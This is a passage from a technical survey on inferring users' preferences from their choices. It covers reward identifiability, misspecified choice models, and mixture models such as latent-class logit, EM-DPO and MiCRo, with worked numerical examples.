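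Observing choices in a second environment can further constrain the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward function drives behaviour in both environments, and the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how heavily the chooser discounts the future, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The new path similarly helps distinguish the walker's two possible rewards. With β = 1, the walker takes it on 73% of mornings under the original reward and on fewer than 2% under the alternative, so seeing the walker take it once favours the original by about 40 to 1.

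Observing someone act under a deadline can replace observing them in another environment. If the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows what each final state is worth, the way behaviour shifts as the deadline approaches can also determine the reward up to a constant. This works only if the available actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states.

All these theorems assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the reward. With a new user, the errors in the estimated policy are already large. If she picks the longer answer 40 times out of 50, her true rate of picking it could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, which at β = 1 means a reward difference between 0.8 and 2.3.

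### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the rule by which a person turns values into choices. They represent the values as a reward function and the rule as a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

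The user who picks the longer answer 80% of the time now has at least three explanations.

| What she values | How she chooses | Picks longer | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer is worth 1.39 more | Logit rule, β = 1 | 80% | Long answers |
| The longer answer is worth 1.39 less | Logit rule, β = −1, so she tends to pick what she likes less | 80% | Short answers |
| Neither answer is worth anything | She clicks the longer one 80% of the time regardless | 80% | It makes no difference |

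A person's behaviour always stays the same if we reverse the sign of every reward and give her a planner that pursues the opposite of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann's formal version deals with choosers who never act at random, but the argument is the same. They show that for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.

Watching the person in more environments exposed the doorway mistake, but it can't rule out the anti-rational explanation, which matches her behaviour in every environment. If an observer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

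Scientists faced with too many explanations usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, known as *Kolmogorov complexity*. Adding two minus signs to the shortest program for the true pair produces the anti-rational pair. With a few more lines, the program can instead run the true planner on the true reward to get the policy, then output a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy, along with a reward of zero everywhere. So neither false pair can be much more complex than the true one.

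They also argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the empty-reward pair, which needs nothing beyond the behaviour itself. A realistic planner has to describe human biases in detail. For anchoring, where an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, it would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This further claim is less secure than the argument from minus signs, because it is a conjecture and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their case for it as mostly qualitative. The whole argument also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since anyone could design a language that expresses the true pair in a single character. But even without the further claim, the minus signs mean that an assistant can't use a preference for simplicity to decide whether to give the user more or less of what she clicks on.

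### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that can't be learned from any observation. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

One obvious assumption to add is that β is positive, so that people pick better options more often than worse ones. Most existing systems assume this without saying so, and it rules out the anti-rational explanation. But the assumption can fail. For example, a user who believes that one star is the top rating behaves exactly like someone with a negative β.

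Assuming a positive β also doesn't rule out another of Armstrong and Mindermann's false explanations, in which the person values only doing exactly what she does. Every habit and slip then counts as a goal, and the assistant reproduces them all. Assuming more rationality doesn't help, because this explanation already treats her as perfectly rational. The observer could require that rewards depend only on outcomes, such as which answer she ends up reading, but that is another normative assumption, and it would be wrong about someone who enjoys a walk for its own sake.

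Another reply is to learn people's biases in situations where we know their goals. Suppose an experimenter asks the user to find the answer that contains a particular date. She picks the right one 95% of the time when it is on top and 65% of the time when it is underneath. The natural log odds are 2.94 and 0.62, and half the difference, 1.16, is the effect of the top position. In ordinary use the longer answer always appears on top, and she picks it 80% of the time, which gives log odds of 1.39. Subtracting the position effect leaves only about 0.2 for length, so without that effect she would pick the longer answer about 56% of the time.

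The correction works only if the top position influences her choice as much when she reads for herself as when she looks for a date. It also assumes that she wanted to find the date. Both assumptions are easier to believe than a guess about her taste for long answers. Attempts to learn biases more broadly have had less success. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. It also cites a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that an observer that knows how an expert is irrational can sometimes infer the reward better from that expert than from an optimal one.

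### When the choice rule is slightly wrong

No choice rule describes a real person exactly, so an observer has to hope that a small error in the rule causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's theorems give little support to this hope, though Hong and colleagues are more optimistic.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1. They prove that the logit rule tolerates a wrong model of the chooser only if the real chooser behaves exactly like a logit chooser with a slightly different reward. Few realistic errors meet this condition, and no continuous choice rule, including the logit rule, is robust to even tiny changes in behaviour. Suppose a user picks the longer answer 50.5% of the time but would have picked it 49.5% of the time without some small distraction.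 The observer infers a reward difference of +0.02 when the true difference is −0.02, which reverses her preference and makes the distance 1.

This measure ignores how strong the preferences are. A user whose choices are split almost evenly may hardly care which answer she gets, or she may care a great deal and choose carelessly, and we can't tell which from her clicks.

Errors about the future are more troubling. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the chooser's is 0.98. Rewards that differ by shaping at 0.99 look identical to the observer, but for the chooser the shaping bonuses no longer cancel, and each step leaves a residue of 0.01 × Φ(s′). This residue can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. Skalse and Abate prove that any discount error, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one, and they prove the same for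 errors about where actions lead.

A wrong β, by contrast, does no harm on this measure if the observer can rescale the reward, because the inferred reward then has the wrong size but still ranks policies correctly. An observer limited to a fixed list of types can't rescale it. Suppose THOROUGH and BRIEF have rewards of ±1.39, and the observer assumes β = 2 when the truth is 1. Each pick of the longer option then multiplies the odds in favor of THOROUGH by 16 instead of 4, so three such picks give odds of 4,096 to 1 instead of 64 to 1.

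Hong and colleagues also start with a worst case. In their example, a user picks a number between 0 and 1, which we can picture as a slider for answer length. She likes short answers and follows the logit rule, except that she wildly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that her choice probabilities hardly differ from the logit rule's. The observer sees a single choice, at 1, and concludes that she loves long answers. Hong and colleagues prove that a user like this could exist for any set of observed choices, whenever the possible actions form a continuous range. The overvalued values would have to lie exactly where the observed choices fall, which they consider unlikely in practice.

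Their more favourable theorem bounds the error under an extra condition:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed choice probabilities

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and c is a positive number that is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Roughly, the condition is that as a reward parameter rises, an option that has begun to lose appeal never regains it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found a simple nine-square maze that breaks the condition, but many ordinary biases satisfy it. Suppose a user's real reward difference is 1.10, at which the logit rule predicts she will pick the longer option 75% of the time, and the top position raises that to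 80%. The observer then infers a difference of 1.39, which is slightly too high but has the right sign.

To see whether real errors behave this way, Hong and colleagues simulated choosers in small mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Some choosers underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others overvalued rewards that came soon. In each case, a small error in the assumed behaviour went with a small error in the inferred reward. The researchers then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads off to the side. They trained a policy to imitate this play and changed the observer's model in steps from near-perfect play towards that policy. As the model improved, the error in the inferred reward fell.

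The observer's task in these experiments was fairly easy. It had to infer only one number each time, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, and in the continuous version of Lunar Lander it had 10,000 observations. The experiments pooled the human data into a single policy and also used that policy to improve the observer's model. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

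The disagreement is largely about how many reward functions the observer has to consider. When the observer needs to estimate only one or two numbers about a person, a slightly wrong model of how the person chooses probably does little harm. A neural-network reward model can fit the same choices in many more ways, so the failures that Skalse and Abate describe are more likely. They suggest restricting the candidate reward functions, which helps only if the true one is still among them.

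### Options the chooser never saw

An observer can also have the right choice rule but be wrong about what the person was choosing between. Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of the shopper who never noticed the cheap peanuts, measured the effects of such errors in simulation. The choosers demonstrated routes across grids containing lava to a robot that had a mistaken list of the routes available to them. If a chooser takes a route that isn't on the list, the robot can detect the error and fall back on something safe. The experiments covered the cases where the chosen route is on the list, so the robot can't detect the error this way.

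The median loss compared with a robot that had the correct list was zero for every kind of error, but the average loss varied greatly. It was 0.23 when the robot's list held all the chooser's options plus a better one that she lacked, and 2.06 when the two lists only partly overlapped and the best option was missing from hers. A few extreme runs account for much of the 2.06, since there were only 24 runs of each kind and the worst lost 24.7.

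In the worst runs, the robot learned the opposite of the truth. The same can happen with answers of five lengths, numbered from 1 (shortest) to 5, where each step changes the reward by 1.39. Suppose a BRIEF user sees only lengths 4 and 5 and picks 4. This should put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of BRIEF. But if the observer believes she was choosing among lengths 2, 3 and 4, she appears to have picked the longest answer available, and the observer puts the odds at 16 to 1 in favour of THOROUGH.

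Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, which they infer from their results but didn't test. The worst losses came when the robot's list left out some of the chooser's options, and a longer list is less likely to do that. The advice doesn't correct the inference about the BRIEF user. If the observer assumes that she saw all five lengths, the odds are still 16 to 1 in favor of THOROUGH, because she seems to have passed over three shorter answers. A larger set should help most when the chooser could see the option she would like best. An assistant can at least record which answers it displayed, although it usually can't tell which ones the user read.

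People may also rule options out for themselves. In another of the simulations, the chooser considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, as a person might on hearing that word, and so walked through lava to get there. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected stopping short of the goal, so it learned a badly wrong reward.

### Clicks on impulse

So far the chooser has had one set of values, even when her clicks didn't reveal them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, deals with people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want. In their model, a media platform tries to maximise its users' wellbeing but can observe only their engagement. Some users get very little out of long sessions. The platform can also make a series of changes that steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit.

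In an invented example, a user opens a video app for one useful clip, which is worth 3 to her on reflection. Each further clip leaves her 0.5 worse off, but after every clip there is some chance that she watches another on impulse. If that chance is 50%, she watches two clips on average, for a net benefit of 2.5. If the platform makes its clips more tempting and the chance rises to 80%, she watches five and her net benefit falls to 1. At 90% she would watch ten and lose 1.5, so she deletes the app if she foresees this. Her viewing therefore rises until sessions average seven clips, where she breaks even, and drops to zero beyond that point.

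Until that point, an observer that applies the logit rule to each clip would conclude that she likes the app more and more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* finds that changes to the content that raise engagement can make users either happier or less happy. An observer can't tell from viewing figures alone which kind of change the platform has made.

Her decisions about the app as a whole, such as whether to open it or set a time limit, are probably better evidence because they are less impulsive. But treating them as her real preferences is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. That assumption is plausible for most people but wrong for someone who sets a time limit out of guilt and enjoys every clip.

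## Using other people's choices to define types

So far, the types THOROUGH and BRIEF have been given in advance. A real observer doesn't know what types of user there are or how common each one is, and has to infer both from the choices of many people. After that, the observer only has to identify which type a new user resembles, which takes far fewer choices than learning her values from scratch.

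Suppose past users' choices show that THOROUGH and BRIEF users are equally common, and that THOROUGH users prefer an answer with sources 90% of the time and BRIEF users only 30% of the time. A new user who picks the longer answer in two of three comparisons is THOROUGH with probability 0.8, as before. The assistant can then predict that she will prefer an answer with sources with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, although she has never made a choice about sources. If she picks the longer answer all three times, the probability that she is THOROUGH is 0.985 and the prediction rises to 0.89.

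The population also supplies the prior. If 90% of past users were BRIEF, a new user who picked the longer option two times out of three would be only 31% likely to be THOROUGH.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets up the problem this way for language models. It assumes an unknown population of human types, each with its own reward function, and investigates whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few comparisons. A related method, *partial pooling*, estimates a quantity for each person separately, then pulls each estimate towards the group average, most strongly for people with little data. *PEBS* (2026) applies this method to raters who use a 0–100 scale differently, and traces this line of work to a 1979 mixture model of how raters differ.

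### From one logit rule to a mixture

Economists have long known that a single logit rule predicts badly when people differ. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example. Commuters choose a car and a blue bus equally often. The city then adds a red bus, identical except for its color. The red bus should mostly take passengers from the blue bus, but the logit rule assigns each option a third, so the car's predicted share falls from 50% to 33%.

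The problem almost disappears if the 50% comes from two kinds of commuter. Suppose half of them choose the car over a bus 99% of the time, and the other half choose the bus 99% of the time. When the red bus is added, the logit rule gives the car a share of 98.0% among the first half and 0.5% among the second, so its overall share drops only to 49.3%.

A *latent-class logit model* generalises this to K types:

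P(option c) = η₁ × P(c | z₁) + η₂ × P(c | z₂) + … + η_K × P(c | z_K)

Here η_k is the share of people who belong to type z_k, and P(c | z_k) is the logit rule with that type's own reward function. The word "latent" means that nobody observes the types directly. A *mixed logit model* replaces the list of types with a continuous distribution g(w) over people's weights:

P(option c) = ∫ P(c | w) g(w) dw

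The latent-class model is the special case in which g puts all its probability on K points. McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that, under regularity conditions, mixed logit models can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired.

When the same person makes several choices, the model multiplies their probabilities within each type before averaging over types:

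P(all of a person's choices) = sum over k of η_k × P(first choice | z_k) × P(second choice | z_k) × …

The order matters because a person keeps the same type from one choice to the next. In a population that is half THOROUGH and half BRIEF, a user picks the longer answer twice in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. If a new type were drawn for each choice, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

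Scheid and colleagues point out that the components can also represent one person's changing states, such as intent or mood. Two choices made on different days may then come from different components, and multiplying them as above would be a mistake.

### Learning the types by expectation-maximisation

Fitting the mixture means estimating users' types and each type's reward function together. We need the types to fit a reward function to each type's choices, and we need the reward functions to infer each user's probable type with Bayes' rule. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in general form in 1977, starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

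The expectation step computes the probability q(i, k) that person i belongs to type k, using the current guess:

q(i, k) = η_k × P(choices of i | z_k) / [sum over all types l of η_l × P(choices of i | z_l)]

This is Bayes' rule with the current shares as the prior. The maximisation step then refits the shares and the reward functions:

η_k = average of q(i, k) over all people

r_k = the reward function that maximises the sum over people of q(i, k) × log P(choices of i | r_k)

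Each person's choices count towards every type, in proportion to the probability that the person belongs to it. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change, and no repetition makes the observed choices less likely under the model.

For example, suppose 100 users each make three comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer. 26 pick the longer answer every time, 24 pick it twice, 24 once and 26 never. We expect these numbers from 50 THOROUGH and 50 BRIEF users, but the observer doesn't know that. It starts by guessing that type A picks the longer answer 60% of the time, type B picks it 40% of the time, and the two types are equally common.

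Under this guess, the odds that a user with three longer picks is type A are (0.6/0.4)³ = 3.375 to 1, a probability of 77.1%. The probability is 60% for a user with two longer picks, 40% for a user with one, and 22.9% for a user with none. Added up over all users, these probabilities give an expected 50 type A users, so type A's share stays at one half. Weighting each user's picks by these probabilities gives type A 98.6 longer picks out of 150, so its rate of longer picks rises to 65.7%.

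| Round | Type A's rate of longer picks | Probability of type A after 2 longer picks of 3 | Probability of type A after 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 60.0% | 77.1% |
| 1 | 65.7% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 78.8% | 78.8% | 98.1% |
| Limit | 80.0% | 80.0% | 98.5% |

Type B's rate falls symmetrically to 20%. The observer has recovered THOROUGH and BRIEF without anyone labelling a user, and its probabilities for a new user are the same as before, 0.8 and 0.985.

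*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies the same steps to language models. Its method, EM-DPO, builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as proportional to the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. EM-DPO keeps K copies of the language model, one per type. The expectation step uses the copies' implied rewards to compute the probability that each user belongs to each type. The refit then trains every copy on all the comparisons, weighting each user's comparisons by the probability that the user belongs to that copy's type.

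One test of EM-DPO used 1,500 simulated users, based on polling data for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. Accuracy, measured for each country with whichever copy suited it best, averaged 73.5% across the four countries, against 73.0% for a single DPO model trained on everyone. But models trained with the true country labels reached only 74.0%, so there was little for any method to gain. EM-DPO did better on the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers, which was larger than the single model's for all four countries. A real assistant would also have to work out which copy to give a new user, a step this test skips by picking the best copy for each country.

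### Starting values, hard assignment and the number of types

EM can get stuck. If the observer starts with both types at 50%, every user gets an equal probability of each type, and the refit returns 50% for both again. In this example almost any other start works, because each early round multiplies a small difference between the types by about 1.7. The outcome is harder to predict with large models, so people usually run EM from several starting points and keep the result that makes the observed choices most likely. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to its starting values. They start it from groups found by *k-means*, a standard algorithm that puts each user in the group with the nearest average.

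Methods such as k-means use *hard assignment*, which places each user entirely in one type. Applied to the 100 users, it puts everyone with two or three longer picks in type A. That group made 126 longer picks out of 150, so the estimated rate is 84% rather than 80%. The estimate is too high because hard assignment removes THOROUGH users who picked two or three shorter answers and counts BRIEF users who picked two or three longer ones as THOROUGH. About 10% of users end up in the wrong type. After three longer picks from a new user, an observer using 84% would reach odds of 145 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. Soft assignment, as in EM, avoids this error, but every copy of the model has to train on every user's data.

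The number of types, K, is harder to settle, because adding types never worsens the best fit to the data already collected. The data also limit how many types the observer can distinguish. Three comparisons about length sort users into four groups, by how many times they picked the longer option. The four group sizes must add up to the total number of users, so only three of them are independent. Two types have three unknowns (two rates and one share). Three types have five unknowns, so the observer would need at least five such comparisons per user.

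Chidambaram and colleagues chose K, the number of types, by testing on held-out users from known groups. The reward gap either peaked at four types or grew only slightly beyond that, and accuracy showed no trend. They used four types for both datasets, although one contained only three simulated personalities, so we shouldn't treat the best-performing K as a count of the kinds of people that exist. As they acknowledge, preferences probably vary continuously, which is a reason to describe each person by a few numbers instead of a type. A new user may also resemble none of the types, whatever K is.

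### What one choice per person can't reveal

Many preference datasets don't record who made each comparison, or include only one comparison from each person. In such data, a population that is half THOROUGH and half BRIEF looks the same as a population of users who don't care about length, because both pick the longer answer 50% of the time. An assistant should find out which length each user wants only in the first population. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) poses the general question of whether disagreement in binary data reflects lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by having to choose, or both.

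Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the ambiguity isn't peculiar to length. Suppose half the population has weights w and the other half has the exact opposite, −w. For two answers whose features differ by d, the share picking the first answer is

0.5 × 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d)) + 0.5 × 1 / (1 + exp(w · d)) = 0.5

because the two fractions always add up to 1. This holds for any w and any pair of answers, so collecting one comparison each from infinitely many people wouldn't reveal w.

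The problem remains when the shares are unequal. A population that is 55% THOROUGH and 45% BRIEF picks the longer answer 53% of the time, as does one that is 10% THOROUGH and 90% indifferent. The rates match because opposite preferences in the first population cancel, leaving only the 10-point difference between the two groups.

These comparisons can also mislead an observer who only wants to know what is best on average. Suppose 80% of users mildly prefer longer answers and pick them 70% of the time, while 20% strongly prefer shorter ones and pick the longer answer 1% of the time. Overall, users pick the longer answer 56% of the time. But the longer answer's reward relative to the shorter one is +0.85 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, which averages to −0.24 across all users, so the shorter answer has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*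 (2025) proves that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons when people differ in this way. The paper also shows that DPO instead ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which depends on how often each answer would win against the others.

### Choosing among three options

Offering three options can distinguish populations that look identical with two. Suppose an assistant offers a long, a medium and a short answer, and each step up in length adds 1.39 to the reward for THOROUGH users and subtracts 1.39 from it for BRIEF users.

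| Population | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| All THOROUGH | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| All BRIEF | 4.8% | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| Half THOROUGH, half BRIEF | 40.5% | 19.0% | 40.5% |
| All indifferent | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

One choice from each of many users is enough to tell the mixed population from the indifferent one, because only the mixed population avoids the medium answer.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. If people choose among at least three options by the logit rule, their rewards are weighted sums of known features, and some further conditions hold, then one choice from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution g(w) of the weights.

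The Carleman condition rules out distributions with too many extreme weights. Let m_l be the average of ‖w‖^l, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Every m_l must be finite, and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this condition.

Another condition is that the features of every option vary over an open set containing zero, so that the options differ slightly in every possible direction. A dataset of real answers contains finitely many combinations of features, so it can only approximate this condition.

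Finally, people's weights must be independent of the options they see. An assistant breaks this condition once it starts personalising. If it shows the longest answers only to users it believes to be THOROUGH, the choices no longer come from a fair sample of users.

To test the idea, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities. P1 and P2, which were exact opposites, each made up 30% of users, and P3 made up the remaining 40%. The researchers used 990 phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored for one of five personality traits, and made each user's reward depend on the traits that the user valued. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases.

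| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| k-means then DPO, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| k-means then DPO, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate DPO models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The paper concludes that EM-DPO with three options performs best on both reward gaps and accuracy, but that isn't true of accuracy for P3. For P3, EM-DPO was more accurate with two options (65.1%) than with three (63.4%), and the single model beat both. The single model's lead makes sense because P1 and P2 largely cancel in pooled data, leaving a model that mostly reflects P3.

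Weighted by group size, EM-DPO averages 60.4% with three options and 58.0% with two. The single model also averages 58.0%, so learning types from two-option choices gained nothing overall, as the theory predicts. Three options helped, but only a little compared with the 74.4% average of models given the true types. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement. Picking the best of three phrases shows that it beats two others, so these users supplied more information than users who compared two. A fairer test would give the two-option users a second comparison and record which user made it.

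### Linking choices made by the same person

Linking just two comparisons to the same user breaks the tie in the length example. A THOROUGH user picks the longer answer both times with probability 0.64 and the shorter one both times with probability 0.04, so the two picks agree 68% of the time. BRIEF users' picks also agree 68% of the time, while indifferent users' picks agree only 50% of the time. With 100 users, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so an 18-point gap would usually be easy to see.

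This narrows the case against binary comparisons. The abstract of the Chidambaram paper states that binary comparisons can't identify preferences from "finite user data and infinite users", but the proof covers only the case where each person makes one comparison. It therefore helps to record which comparisons came from the same person, even under a pseudonym.

Two linked comparisons still don't identify the whole population. Suppose 18% of users always pick the longer answer, 18% always pick the shorter one, and 64% pick at random. A user's two choices then agree 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of the time, the same as in the population of THOROUGH and BRIEF users. A third comparison doesn't help, since both populations have the same shares of users who pick the longer answer zero, one, two and three times. A fourth does distinguish them, because 41% of THOROUGH and BRIEF users pick the same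 length all four times, compared with 44% of users in the other population.

The difference matters for the user who picked the longer answer in two of three comparisons. If the population consists of THOROUGH and BRIEF users, she is 80% likely to be THOROUGH and will pick the longer answer next time with probability 0.68. In the other population, only users who pick at random vary their choices, so she must be one of them, and the probability is 0.5. Agreement can also come from habit, as when an indifferent user keeps clicking the answer in the same position.

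With enough comparisons from one person, the observer doesn't need the population. Chidambaram and colleagues show that d comparisons that differ in independent ways determine a reward with d weights, provided the observer knows the exact probability of each choice. But estimating those probabilities takes repeated choices, and a realistic reward model has far more weights than the number of choices a new user will ever make.

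Comparisons can sometimes identify the types even when they aren't linked to the people who made them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, study populations with exactly two types who compare the same items. They prove that with at least five items, the frequencies of the pairwise choices determine both types' scores and their shares of the population, except in a set of cases with zero volume. If people instead pick the best of three items at a time, four items overall are enough.

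Five items matter because five is the smallest number that gives at least as many pairs as unknowns. Two types ranking n items have 2n − 1 unknowns, which are n − 1 free scores for each type and one unknown share. Four items give seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five items give nine unknowns and ten pairs. The five-item result doesn't contradict the proof about w and −w, because populations of exact opposites are among its exceptions. Real populations rarely contain exact opposites, but one that is close to the exceptions may need an enormous sample. Zhang and colleagues assume exact frequencies and leave aside how many people it would take to estimate them.

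### How many comparisons clustering needs

In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) study the sample size needed when the observer knows who made each comparison. Their n users belong to r equally large types and compare items from the same set of m. Ten items form 45 pairs, so if a user has compared only a few pairs, most of the 45 entries in that user's record are empty. Wu and colleagues therefore reduce each record to a *net-win vector*, which lists each item's wins minus its losses. A user who prefers A to B, A to C and B to C gets +2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. With ten items, this replaces the 45 entries with ten numbers, which removes a lot of noise while roughly preserving the distances between types.

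The algorithm then puts users with similar net-win vectors in the same cluster and fits one set of scores to each cluster. It uses different parts of the data for the two steps so that chance patterns in the clustering don't carry over into the scores. Wu and colleagues prove that it estimates almost everyone's scores accurately if the number of comparisons per type is of the order of

r × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)²

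If there are about as many items as users, each user has to supply roughly r² comparisons, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with m. Doubling the number of types therefore quadruples the number of comparisons each user has to supply. The fitted scores stay close to the true scores even when a few users are in the wrong cluster, so hard assignment is less risky here than in the example with three comparisons.

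The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but its constants are far too large for planning a study. With 1,000 users, 1,000 items and two types, its clustering condition requires about 337,000 comparisons per user. Clustering should need far fewer in practice. The method also requires many users to compare the same items, which suits films or products better than an assistant whose answers are new each time. An assistant would have to compare users on features of its answers, such as length or tone.

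### Bounding what the data leave open

When the population isn't identifiable, an observer can report every prediction that fits the data instead of picking one. Scheid and colleagues do this for new choice sets, such as a streaming catalogue with new titles. They find the highest and lowest probability that a given choice can have under any distribution of preferences that reproduces all the observed choice probabilities. They find each by solving a *linear program*, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns.

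Suppose an assistant has offered only long and short answers, users have picked each half the time, and it may now add a medium one. If each user's reward rises or falls steadily with length, the share choosing the medium answer could be anywhere from almost zero, if half the users strongly prefer long answers and half strongly prefer short ones, to a third, if everyone is indifferent. With THOROUGH and BRIEF users the share would be 19%, but any other share in that range fits the two-option data equally well.

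The unknown distribution could involve infinitely many kinds of people, but Scheid and colleagues prove that if the data supply R independent choice probabilities, R + 2 types are always enough to reach any prediction in the range. In the example R is 1, so three types suffice. A fixed grid of candidate types can still make the range too narrow, because the types that produce the extremes may lie between the grid points.

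To check whether a prediction belongs in the range, Scheid and colleagues alternate between two steps, much as EM does, to look for a set of types that reproduces both the data and the prediction. If the procedure finds one, the prediction is possible. If it doesn't, the prediction may still be possible, because the procedure is guaranteed to work only from some starting values. They also give conditions under which estimates of the range's endpoints have approximately normal errors, so an observer with a large sample can attach margins of error to those estimates.

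A wide range for a prediction also helps in deciding what data to collect next. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists feedback richer than binary comparisons as an open problem, and Scheid and colleagues suggest choosing which sets of options to show users in order to narrow the range for a prediction that matters.

### Types that depend on the question

The mixtures so far assume that the same types, in the same proportions, apply to every question. This doesn't suit the user who wants long answers about medicine and short ones about opening hours. One solution is to add her pattern as a type of its own, but the list grows quickly as topics multiply. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, instead let the proportions depend on the prompt:

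P(a over b | prompt) = sum over k of η_k(prompt) × P(a over b | prompt, z_k)

A small neural network, the *router*, reads the prompt and produces the proportions. It might give THOROUGH 90% of the weight on a medical question and 10% on a question about opening hours. Shen and colleagues train the router and the K reward functions together on ordinary comparisons, with a penalty that keeps any one type from taking all the weight.

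MiCRo assigns a type to each comparison rather than to each person, even when the same person made several. The model therefore doesn't use the agreement between a user's choices that accounted for the difference between 50% and 68%. It learns something closer to a set of criteria, such as humour or accuracy, and when each one matters.

A second stage adapts the router to more specific context, such as an instruction that the user wants a clear explanation. For each new comparison, it updates the proportions by

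new η_k ∝ old η_k × P(observed choice | z_k)^(1/τ)

where τ controls how strongly one choice shifts the weights. At τ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, the same calculation as EM's expectation step. The router then learns to produce the updated proportions from the prompt and the context, so that it can apply them to new users.

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2 and RPR, two datasets in which answers are judged by criteria such as coherence, verbosity and humour. They gave the router 50 examples with context for each criterion.

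| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | Mixture with fixed proportions | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

MiCRo has the highest average in every row. Its 16-point lead over the single model in the second row is partly due to a weak baseline, since a single model trained on the much larger preference-700K collection scores 80.0% on the same test. The mixture with fixed proportions doesn't reliably beat the single model, as we should expect, since it uses no information about the user.

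In these tests, each criterion stands in for a user, and the router's context states which criterion applies. This is much easier than inferring an unstated taste from a few clicks. Shen and colleagues leave implicit signals, such as a user's behaviour over several turns of conversation, to future work. Even with the criterion stated, MiCRo scored 85.1% on verbosity in HelpSteer2, below the single model's 88.2% and the fixed mixture's 90.1%.

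## Describing each person by a few numbers instead of a type

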